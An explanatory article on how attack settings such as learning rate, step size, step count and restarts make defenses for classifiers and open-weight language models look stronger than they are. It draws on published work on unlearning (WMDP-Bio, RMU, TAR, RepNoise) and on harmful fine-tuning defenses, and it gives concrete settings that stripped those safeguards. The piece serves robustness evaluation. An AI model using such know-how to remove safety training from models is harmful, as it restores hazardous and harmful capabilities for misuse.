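# Attacker hyperparameters and robustness claims in AI safety research

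## What a robustness claim says, and which choices belong to the attacker

A robustness claim is a claim that a machine-learning model keeps some property even when someone tries to remove it. For example, an image classifier might still label photographs correctly after an adversary alters their pixels, or a language model might still be unable to answer questions about dangerous pathogens after an adversary retrains it. Researchers who propose a defense usually support such a claim by attacking their own model and reporting how little the attack achieved. The attack has its own hyperparameters, which are settings that whoever runs it chooses beforehand, such as how far to move at each step and when to stop. Badly chosen settings make an attack fail, and the result can look exactly like what a strong defense would produce.

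Developers and outside testers often disagree about how robust the same kind of defense is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of open-weight models. According to that review, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, whereas outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Outside testers also use different data and kinds of attack, so hyperparameters probably explain only part of the difference.

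### An attack is an optimization run

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a program expresses how wrong the output is as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Training repeats this update many times. Attackers also use a loss and its gradient, but for a different purpose.

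In the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the model makes a mistake, the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the task as a constrained maximization. Given an image *x* that the classifier correctly assigns to class *c*, find an image *z* that makes the loss for class *c* as large as possible, on condition that the distance between *x* and *z* is at most ε (epsilon). One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so that ε caps how much each pixel may move. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats one update:

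*z* ← P(*z* + η∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, η is the step size, and P projects the image back into the permitted region whenever a step carries it outside.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model changes its weights instead of its input, using gradient descent on a loss that decreases as the unwanted answers become more likely.

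Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the attacker's best available point. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered image through the classifier and checking the label. But an attack may fail either because no adversarial image exists or because the run missed it.

### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 test images, and an attack finds adversarial versions of 400 of them. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%, the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial version. A better attack might also find adversarial versions of some of the remaining 600, so the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 60%.

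If A is the set of all attacks open to the adversary and T is the set that the evaluator ran, then T is a subset of A, and the worst result over A is at least as bad for the defender as the worst result over T. Adding runs to T can narrow this gap, but the results from T alone can't show how much of it remains. When the score measures recovered knowledge, it is a lower bound on what an adversary could recover. For example, if a model answers 30% of the questions after an attack, an adversary could get at least 30% out of it, so the result is still an upper bound on the model's robustness.

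Average performance is much easier to measure than worst-case performance. Researchers can estimate ordinary accuracy by sampling a few hundred inputs and taking the mean, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that there is no such shortcut for the worst case, which is usually intractable to compute exactly. The paper gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for one.

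Guaranteeing robustness requires a proof, which establishes a lower bound on robustness. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that such proofs mostly applied to networks designed for the purpose and covered only a specific set of examples. The claims about language models considered here are based on failed attacks instead.

Robustness claims warrant caution even when a defense's developers have tried adaptive attacks, which are attacks fitted to the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences whose developers had tried such attacks.

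### Three kinds of claim

Claims about adversarial examples concern small changes to an input, where ε is the maximum size of the change. Much recent safety work makes two other kinds of claim, about knowledge and about released weights.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, and the attacker tries to bring that knowledge back. The usual test in biology is WMDP-Bio, part of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of four-choice questions written as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and closely related information, and guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method lowered one seven-billion-parameter model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They assumed an adversary who reaches the model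 through its provider's interface, and they said that the method does not stop people from retraining an openly released model to relearn the material. A relearning attack on that method, which fine-tunes the model to see how much knowledge comes back, therefore tests a kind of robustness that its developers did not claim.

A low score on WMDP-Bio suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not establish that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A model can also answer some questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they built a subset of 868 questions by discarding those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. If a model's score on the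 full test rises from 25% to 40% after an attack, part of the rise may therefore come from the model getting better at multiple-choice tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, add that the score is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned certain categories of knowledge.

Tamper resistance is the claim that a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights. It matters most for open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The attacker in Hossain and colleagues' tests has full access to the weights and succeeds if the model complies with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Without the second condition the results would be misleading, because a model could score as more harmful yet be of little practical use. When the researchers searched only for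 maximum harmfulness, one model's score on a general test fell from 59% to 18%. The same fine-tuning attack can also test unlearning, and some developers claim both that the knowledge is gone and that it stays gone after the weights are public.

WMDP-Bio measures what a model knows rather than whether it refuses harmful requests, so it is the wrong test when refusal is the safeguard. Many evaluators use BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of question-and-answer pairs that paid annotators labeled as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. An evaluator puts harmful questions to the attacked model, and a classifier scores the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Annotators of the larger release agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so the standard of harm behind the score is somewhat uncertain.

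### The settings of a fine-tuning attack

The relearning attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) illustrates most of the relevant settings. It fine-tunes an unlearned model on 50 documents from the material the model was supposed to forget, then measures how much accuracy returns.

A *step* is one update of the weights. The *learning rate*, here 0.00001 (1e-5), sets how far each step moves them. The experiments in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrate that an attack recovers nothing when the rate is too low and wrecks the model when it is too high. The *batch size* is the number of training examples used in each step, here 4. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data. If each document counts as one example, 50 documents in batches of 4 take 13 steps per epoch, so the attack's five epochs take about 65 steps, far below its cap of 500.

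The *optimizer* is the rule that converts gradients into updates. This attack uses AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's updates separately, so the same learning rate can have quite a different effect under another optimizer. A *schedule* changes the learning rate during the run. *Warmup* is the initial period when the rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Here it lasts for 3% of the run, or about two steps by the count above, and the rate then declines linearly. A *seed* is the number that initializes the random number generator, which determines the order of the training documents, among other things. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

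The attacker also chooses which weights to train. *Full fine-tuning* updates all of them. The paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. A square block of weights with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, as used in the TRIAGE attack, represents a change to that block as the product of two thin matrices, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training requires far fewer computing resources, but the attacker can make only a restricted set of changes to the weights.

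Fine-tuning attacks differ enormously in size. To test models trained from scratch on text with the hazardous biology filtered out, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), at a learning rate of 2e-5. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, which works out to roughly 9,300 steps, more than a hundred times as many as in the smaller attack. They made two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, and an attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A reader told only that a model "resists fine-tuning" can't know which of the two attacks it withstood.

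### Limits of the threat model and limits of the evaluation

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness either cannot be refuted or can be refuted trivially, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the image with a different one. The restrictions also apply to critics of a defense. If a defender claims robustness up to a certain distance from the original image, an adversarial image beyond that distance may be interesting, but it does not break the defense.

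Qi and colleagues compare a robustness claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the tools and the time, but not how hard the tester leans on the drill. If pressing harder with the same tools opened the safe within 15 minutes, the safe would not deserve its rating.

Attacks on models have both kinds of limit. In the earlier notation, the threat model determines A, the set of attacks the claim covers, and the evaluator's settings determine T, the few attacks that someone ran.

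| Claim | Limits that can define the threat model | Choices that belong to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier withstands adversarial examples | The distance ε and how to measure it; whether the attacker can see the weights | Step size, number of steps, loss function, number of random starting points |
| Removed knowledge stays removed | Access through an interface or to the weights; the data an attacker can obtain | Learning rate, batch size, schedule, stopping point, seed |
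| A safeguard survives fine-tuning of released weights | The kinds of modification in scope; total computing power; how much general ability the attacker wants to keep | The same settings, and full fine-tuning or LoRA unless the claim excludes one of them |

An invented case shows how the two columns get mixed up. A developer announces that a model's WMDP-Bio accuracy "stays at 27% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers". The evaluation used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a single seed. Most readers will take the announcement to mean that an adversary with the weights, the papers and enough computing power for 1,000 steps cannot raise the accuracy. Someone else then fine-tunes the model on the same papers for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, and it reaches 60%. The second run used no more computing power than the first and stayed within every condition in the announcement.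 The developer measured one run correctly but described the result as a property of the model. If the second run had needed a hundred times the computing power, the original claim would still hold, because it specified 1,000 steps.

This mistake can also occur in real papers. Qi and colleagues note that RepNoise, a defense for open-weight models, was evaluated only within a certain range of learning rates, although its stated threat model did not limit the attacker to that range.

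The number of attack steps may be part of the robustness claim or a choice that belongs to the attacker. It may represent a compute budget, which limits real attackers too, or it may just be where the evaluator stopped. Readers can tell which only if the evaluation states it explicitly. The TRIAGE evaluation states that it used a single setting and did not search for a stronger attack, that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and that it claims only to rank the models under that fixed budget. A single setting can support a claim this modest.

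This standard could seem too severe, because real attackers have limited skill and patience, and a defense that fails only under carefully tuned settings still makes their work harder. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defenses they broke may require more effort from an adversary in some cases. But this supports only a claim about the effort an attack takes, which needs evidence of how many settings an attacker would have to try. For open weights, the added difficulty may also be short-lived, since the first person to find a working configuration can publish it for everyone else.

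### Who moves first

The defender fixes the model's weights before releasing or deploying it. The attacker then chooses the attack's settings, and can test them on the finished model, discard any number of failed runs and keep the best. With open-weight models, the defender cannot respond by changing copies that have already been downloaded.

An evaluator who stands in for the attacker must likewise wait until the defense is fully specified before trying to evade it. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* sets this order because a defender who keeps patching against each known attack can go on indefinitely without changing anything fundamental. Settings carried over from earlier work fail this requirement, since earlier researchers chose them before the defense existed and tuned them against other models. The practice persisted well into the era of language models.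 In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticized evaluations of defenses against malicious prompts for relying on fixed lists of attack strings, or on weak optimization methods not designed with the defense in mind.

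## Choosing the learning rate or step size

Evaluators often take the learning rate for an attack from earlier papers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, for example, uses 1e-5 for its relearning attack, the cautious end of the 1e-5 to 5e-5 range that typically worked in earlier attacks on unlearned models. A rate chosen this way may not suit a new model, because the rates at which gradient descent works depend on the shape of that model's loss.

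### Why a rate can be too low or too high

Consider an attacker who trains a single weight *w*, and suppose that the loss is lowest when *w* equals some value *m*. The simplest loss of this kind is a quadratic:

loss = ½*L*(*w* − *m*)²

Here *L* is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as *w* moves. The gradient is *L*(*w* − *m*), so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes *w* to *w* − η*L*(*w* − *m*). Call the distance from *w* to *m* the error. Subtracting *m* from both sides shows what a step does to it:

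new error = (1 − η*L*) × old error

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor. With *L* = 1, the results look like this:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold | Error left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | about 2,300 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 230 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 22 | practically none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | never | grows without limit |

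Suppose an evaluator runs this attack for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Most of the error remains because the rate is too low, but the evaluator reports that the model largely withstood 500 steps of training. At a rate of 0.1, an attacker would have cut the error to a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps, with less than a twentieth of the computation.

At rates between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so *w* jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it each time. At exactly 2, *w* bounces between the same two points. Above 2, each jump lands farther from the minimum than the last, and at 2.1 the error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. An evaluator who tried only that rate would also see the attack fail.

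A real network has very many weights, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, and the flattest then determines how long the attack takes. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, any rate above 0.02 diverges. At 0.01, a single step removes the error in the sharp direction, but the error in the flat direction takes about 230 steps to shrink tenfold.

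Similar limits hold for losses that are not quadratic. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard result for a loss whose gradient changes by at most *L* times the distance moved. One step of gradient descent lowers such a loss by at least η(1 − η*L*/2) times the squared length of the gradient. This guarantee is greatest at η = 1/*L* and disappears at 2/*L*. SpecDef, a defense from the same paper, exploits this limit by raising the curvature until training diverges at ordinary learning rates. Language-model attackers mostly use AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, so the two ways of failing carry over to their attacks, but the numbers in the table do not.

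### Step size and restarts in attacks on images

One of the clearest published cases comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several defenses that act on a classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before converting them into probabilities. One, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits during training and adds random noise to the training images. It takes much less compute than adversarial training, the established defense, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

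*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested logit pairing defenses on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. By default, PGD took 40 steps of size 2.55 from one random starting point within this limit.

Those defaults may be too small. Under this measure of distance, PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full step size, so forty steps of 2.55 can move a pixel by at most 102. The permitted band can be as wide as 153, from 76.5 below the original value to 76.5 above it, so a pixel that starts near one edge may be unable to reach the other. With a step size of 50, it can cross the band in four steps. Large steps are also less risky here than in fine-tuning, because the projection keeps the attack from diverging.

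Mosbach and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images:

| Model | Step 2.55, 40 steps, 1 start | Step 50, 200 steps, 1 start | Step 50, 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The second attack differs from the first in both step size and number of steps, so the fall from 70.6% to 39.0% does not measure the effect of step size alone. To examine the two settings separately, the researchers also ran PGD over a grid of both, drew heat maps of the resulting accuracy, and concluded that the defaults were weaker than a larger step size with more steps. The third attack differs from the second only in its restarts, so the further fall to 5.0% comes entirely from trying more starting points.

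Restarts matter because a squeezed model's loss has many local maxima as the image varies. An attack that runs from one starting point often stops at a local maximum even though the loss is much higher elsewhere. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. If one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial image, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but the chance that 10,000 independent runs all fail is less than 0.005%.

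Mosbach and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. They used a model trained with clean logit pairing, a related defense that penalizes differences between the logits of different images. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct digit. If *p* is below 0.1, the other nine digits share more than 0.9, so at least one is more probable than the correct digit and the model misclassifies the image. A loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, therefore guarantees an error. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached that level.

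The strongest attack used up to two million steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. In the notes that accompany their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the researchers say that they could break these models only with many steps and many restarts, and they invite others to find attacks that need less computation. A developer who claimed only that attacks on a squeezed model take a lot of computation might therefore be right. But the threat model in these tests gave the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier and limited only the change to the image, so robust accuracy under it is at most 5.0%.

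Another objection is that Kannan and colleagues had not released any squeezed models, so Mosbach and colleagues had to train their own. But they did test one model the developers had released, which used adversarial logit pairing, a defense that draws the logits of an image and its adversarial version together. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the model's robust accuracy fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under the strongest one.

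The adversarially trained model lost only about seven percentage points of accuracy on MNIST under the attack that defeated logit squeezing. Attack settings that break an undefended model may still be far too weak for a defended one. The default attack already reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, so an evaluator who checked the attack only on that model would have found nothing wrong.

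Weak attack settings can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images, logit squeezing scored 27.0% under the default attack and adversarial training scored 16.0%. Under the strongest attack, logit squeezing scored 1.7% and adversarial training scored 6.7%. That attack used a step size of 4 instead of 2, 400 steps instead of 10, and 100 starting points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, for example, claims only to rank models under one fixed attack, and that ranking may not hold under a stronger one.

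Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly chosen nearby images. With one starting point, it reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing on MNIST to 54.1%. This made it stronger than the default PGD attack but weaker than PGD with more and larger steps, so adding SPSA did not make up for the poor default settings of PGD.

### Learning rates in relearning attacks

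Rosati and colleagues attacked ten defended language models that other researchers had made public, fine-tuning each at learning rates between 1e-6 and 3e-5. They updated all the weights and repeated each run with three seeds. The defenses included RMU, which is Li and colleagues' unlearning method, as well as TAR and RepNoise, which are meant to resist hostile fine-tuning. Rosati had also led the earlier work on RepNoise.

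The researchers trained the model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio and measured accuracy on another 255 of its questions. Each run lasted at most 510 steps, which is three passes through the training set at six questions per step. A run ended early if accuracy passed 60% or if the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) doubled. The researchers treated a doubling as a collapse that counts in the defender's favor.

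Each cell below gives the average number of steps before the run ended, with the average final accuracy in brackets. For example, "126 (0.609)" means the attack passed 60% after about 126 steps, while "510 (0.307)" means it used all its steps and reached only 30.7%. None of the runs in these rows ended in collapse.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Rate 1e-6 | Rate 5e-6 | Rate 1e-5 | Rate 3e-5 |
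|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 40 (0.625) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.651) |
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |

TAR would look almost perfect to an evaluator who tested only the lowest learning rate, 1e-6. At that rate, three passes through the training questions raised the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points, or about four of the 255 test questions. At a rate five times higher, accuracy passed 60% in about a quarter as many steps.

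The lowest rate also exaggerates differences between defenses. At 1e-6, RepNoise finished nine points below RMU and looked clearly more robust, but at 5e-6 both lasted 40 steps. TAR lasted longer than either, and at 5e-6 it took about four times as many steps as the undefended model. Part of that gap comes from the undefended model's much higher starting score.

The choice of training data limits what we can conclude from the 60% figure. The attacks raised the defended models' scores well above 48.2%, the undefended model's score before any attack, so they did more than restore what that model could already answer. The models may also have learned new facts from the training questions or become better at this particular test. This problem affects the comparison between learning rates less, because every column used the same data.

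The stopping rule is fairly lenient on the attacker. A run that raised the model's perplexity by 90% would still count as a success, though some attackers would want a less degraded model.

### Slow attacks and stalled attacks

The quadratic example suggests a way to tell whether the runs at 1e-6 were merely slow. When η*L* is small, the error after *t* steps is close to e^(−η*Lt*) times the original error. The error depends on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so an attacker can compensate for a rate five times lower by training five times as long.

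For TAR, multiplying 510 steps by a learning rate of 1e-6 gives 0.00051, while the successful runs at 5e-6 needed about 0.00063, so the low-rate attack may have stopped too soon. For RMU, the successful runs needed only 0.0002, yet the low-rate attack fell short of 60% with a product more than twice as large. The figures for RepNoise are the same. These products are rough because the learning rate rose and fell during each run, but accounting for the schedule does not change either comparison. Proportionally slower progress at the low rate therefore can't explain the results for RMU and RepNoise.

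In tests of harmful fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues trained models on harmful answers from BeaverTails and ended each run once the model's harmfulness score passed 0.6. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the undefended model passed that score in about 293 steps, while the model defended with RepNoise was still at 0.098 after 2,597 steps. At 5e-6, the defended model passed it in about 216 steps. The lower rate was therefore far too low to test RepNoise, even though it was high enough to train the undefended model.

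Looking for an explanation in the curvature, the researchers found no sign that the earlier defenses raise it overall, since the strength of the weight matrices was close to that of the original model. Their measurements fit better with a loss that is nearly flat in the directions the attack needs, so small steps make hardly any progress. In runs where RepNoise and two other defenses withstood the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing.

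As a test, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights, which increased the curvature slightly but left the models' outputs unchanged. RMU, which had lasted all 510 steps before the change, then passed 60% in about 23 steps. They regard flat regions as the most consistent explanation but have not ruled out other causes. Either way, running a low-rate attack for longer is no substitute for trying higher rates.

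### Finding the range to search

For attacks on images, the size of the permitted region gives a natural range of step sizes. An attack with *n* steps needs a step size of at least 2ε/*n* to move a pixel from one edge of the region to the other, and a step size of 2ε does so in one step. With 40 steps, the range in the MNIST tests is about 3.8 to 153, so the default of 2.55 lies below it. Some later attacks, such as Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, adjust the step size automatically as they run.

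Fine-tuning has no such geometric limits, so the evaluator has to find usable limits by experiment on a reference model. The lower limit is the rate at which the model learns almost nothing within the allowed number of steps, and the upper limit is the rate that destroys its general ability. Rosati and colleagues found that no run below 1e-6 reached the target in 510 steps, while above 3e-5 the loss fluctuated and perplexity doubled, so they searched between those two rates. The limits in *Distance Is Not Enough* were somewhat higher, with negligible recovery at 5e-6 and substantial damage at 1e-4.

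The reference model must have room to improve. If it answers nearly every test question correctly before training, a score that stays flat does not show that the rate is too low. An evaluator can use a model that never learned the material, or check the rate on a similar task that the reference model does badly at.

These limits depend on the model and the data, so an evaluator should not copy them from another paper. The unfiltered reference model from *Deep Ignorance* learned effectively only at rates of 1e-5 and above, ten times the lowest useful rate for the Llama models in the same study. Data can shift the range just as far. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), attacks that fine-tuned unlearned models on harmful data did the most damage at rates between 1e-6 and 1e-5, while attacks that used benign data did the most between 1e-7 and 1e-6. An evaluator who used the first range for the benign-data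 attack could have missed most of the rates that worked.

Successive rates within the range should differ by a roughly constant factor, because a change from 1e-6 to 2e-6 matters as much as one from 1e-5 to 2e-5. A search from 1e-6 to 1e-4 might use 1e-6, 3e-6, 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4. Five equally spaced values would include only one rate below 2e-5 and could miss every rate that works.

The evaluator then has to repeat the search on the defended model, because a rate that works on the undefended model can fail there. In the RepNoise results, a rate that trained the undefended model in a few hundred steps made almost no progress on the defended one. Hossain and colleagues include both searches in one of their *TamperBench* procedures. They first run 40 trials on the undefended model to find the strongest version of a deliberately weakened attack, and use that version to tune the defense. They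 then search the attack settings again on the model with the tuned defense, for both the weakened attack and a full-strength one. Tuning the defenses usually improved their results against the weakened attack, but none of the defenses tested withstood the full-strength one.

If the attack on the defended model is most effective at the highest or lowest rate in the search, the evaluator should extend the range in that direction until the attack weakens or the model stops working.

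## Choosing the number of steps

A learning rate can be too low or too high, but when the number of steps in an attack is wrong, it is almost always too low. The only downside of training for longer is the extra computing time, because attackers can save copies of the model along the way and keep the best one. An evaluator who stops early may record an attack as a failure when more steps would have made it succeed.

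### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known example concerns adversarial logit pairing, which trains a classifier to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their own version of adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defense in their comparison reached 1.5%. The attacker knew the model's weights and could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

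These attacks took at most 10 steps, and each step moved a pixel by at most 2. They could therefore move a pixel by at most 20 in total, which is too little to cross the permitted band of 32.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that its developers had released. The developers' evaluation code ran 20 steps by default, and accuracy fell significantly when Engstrom and colleagues raised the number to 100. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the model classified only 0.6% of the images correctly and chose the attacker's target class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

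The developers acknowledged the result but replied, in private correspondence, that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore reflects a change of model and a new implementation of the attack as well as more steps. Only the change from 20 to 100 steps isolates the effect of the number of steps, and Engstrom and colleagues gave no exact figures for it. Still, the released model clearly failed under the threat model its developers had chosen, and Mosbach and colleagues found a similarly large fall when they compared weak and strong attacks on a single released model.

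Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss during attacks on individual images. The attack needed more steps on the defended model than on an ordinary one, but it still succeeded. When they plotted the loss around test images, the defended model's surface was sometimes bumpier, with lower values close to the original image. At the full pixel limit, both models had an accuracy of roughly zero, so the defense had slowed the attack without making the model more robust.

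### Testing whether an attack has run long enough

Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the number of steps, at least for a few inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. Once the curve levels off, the evaluator should double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't increase.

The guidance's rule of thumb is that attacks with access to the gradient usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1 when each pixel may move by up to 8. The number of steps needed is generally proportional to the maximum pixel change and inversely proportional to the step size. Attacks without gradients can take more than 100,000 queries, and the guidance cites one case in which even a gradient attack needed a million steps. An evaluator can't easily justify a short attack by the attacker's limited resources,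 since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Some defenses pass this test. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) combined adversarial training with added layers that smooth a network's internal signals. Under attack on ImageNet with the same pixel limit of 16, the model's accuracy was 55.7% after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000, and the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Reporting only the 10-step result would have overstated robustness by 13 percentage points, but much of the robustness was real. The 10-step attack could also have misled anyone comparing models, because a related model that won a 2018 competition scored 56.0% after 10 steps, slightly higher than the first model, but only 40.4% after 100.

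However, a curve can also level off when a better attack would still succeed. For example, RepNoise stalled the attacks that Rosati and colleagues ran at low learning rates. Doubling the steps would probably have changed little, but a learning rate five times higher broke the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying different step sizes too, and they say that a number of steps that passes the doubling test is only "probably sufficient".

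Many fine-tuning attacks lower the learning rate toward zero by the last step, so the curve flattens simply because the weights have almost stopped changing. To double the number of steps in such an attack, the evaluator has to set a new learning-rate schedule for the whole run, since extra steps at the end of the old schedule would do almost nothing.

### Continuing a fine-tuning attack

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied this check to defenses against harmful fine-tuning. They built six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) into each of four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned every model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes through the data at eight pairs per step, or 3,375 steps.

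The researchers repeated the attack at peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They tested 21 checkpoints from each run, saved at intervals that grew from one step at the start to more than a thousand at the end. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 new harmful prompts, and an automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the request. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

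In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference after three passes through the data. The six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The results elsewhere were more varied. These four examples are from the highest learning rate:

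| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely in this example, since the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. The attack on CTRAP reduced the model's general ability somewhat. On Qwen3, VAA partly succeeded by ruining the model, whose final score is about what guessing would get on four-choice questions. The harmfulness peak gives an attacker a reason to save copies during the run, although a copy from the peak is useful only if the model still had enough general ability at that point.

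VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, with low harmfulness at every checkpoint and learning rate. But the defense greatly reduced the model's general ability before any attack, from 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr to 0.425.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it suggests, because it includes increases of any size. It includes VAA's runs on Zephyr, and the smallest increase was 0.022. The comparison with the undefended Llama-3.1 is much stronger evidence.

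Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used one random seed per run, one dataset and one training objective, and they varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. They adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biological knowledge to preserving refusals, so its result is weaker evidence about the original method. Their attack was also finite, so they can't say whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for ten passes instead of three.

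The early checkpoints probably understate how quickly an attack can work. The learning rate climbed from zero over the first 337 steps, so by step 104 it was below a third of its peak, and the attack had done the equivalent of about 16 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who compressed the same schedule into 104 steps would get the equivalent of about 52.

### Why protection ends beyond the simulated attack

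Zloczower and colleagues predicted this erosion from the way developers train their defenses. They surveyed fifteen methods and found two broad strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction lets the model learn them but tries to make its general ability collapse in the process. The training objectives behind the fifteen methods follow four patterns:

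| What the developer trains for | Examples | What the protection does not cover |
|---|---|---|
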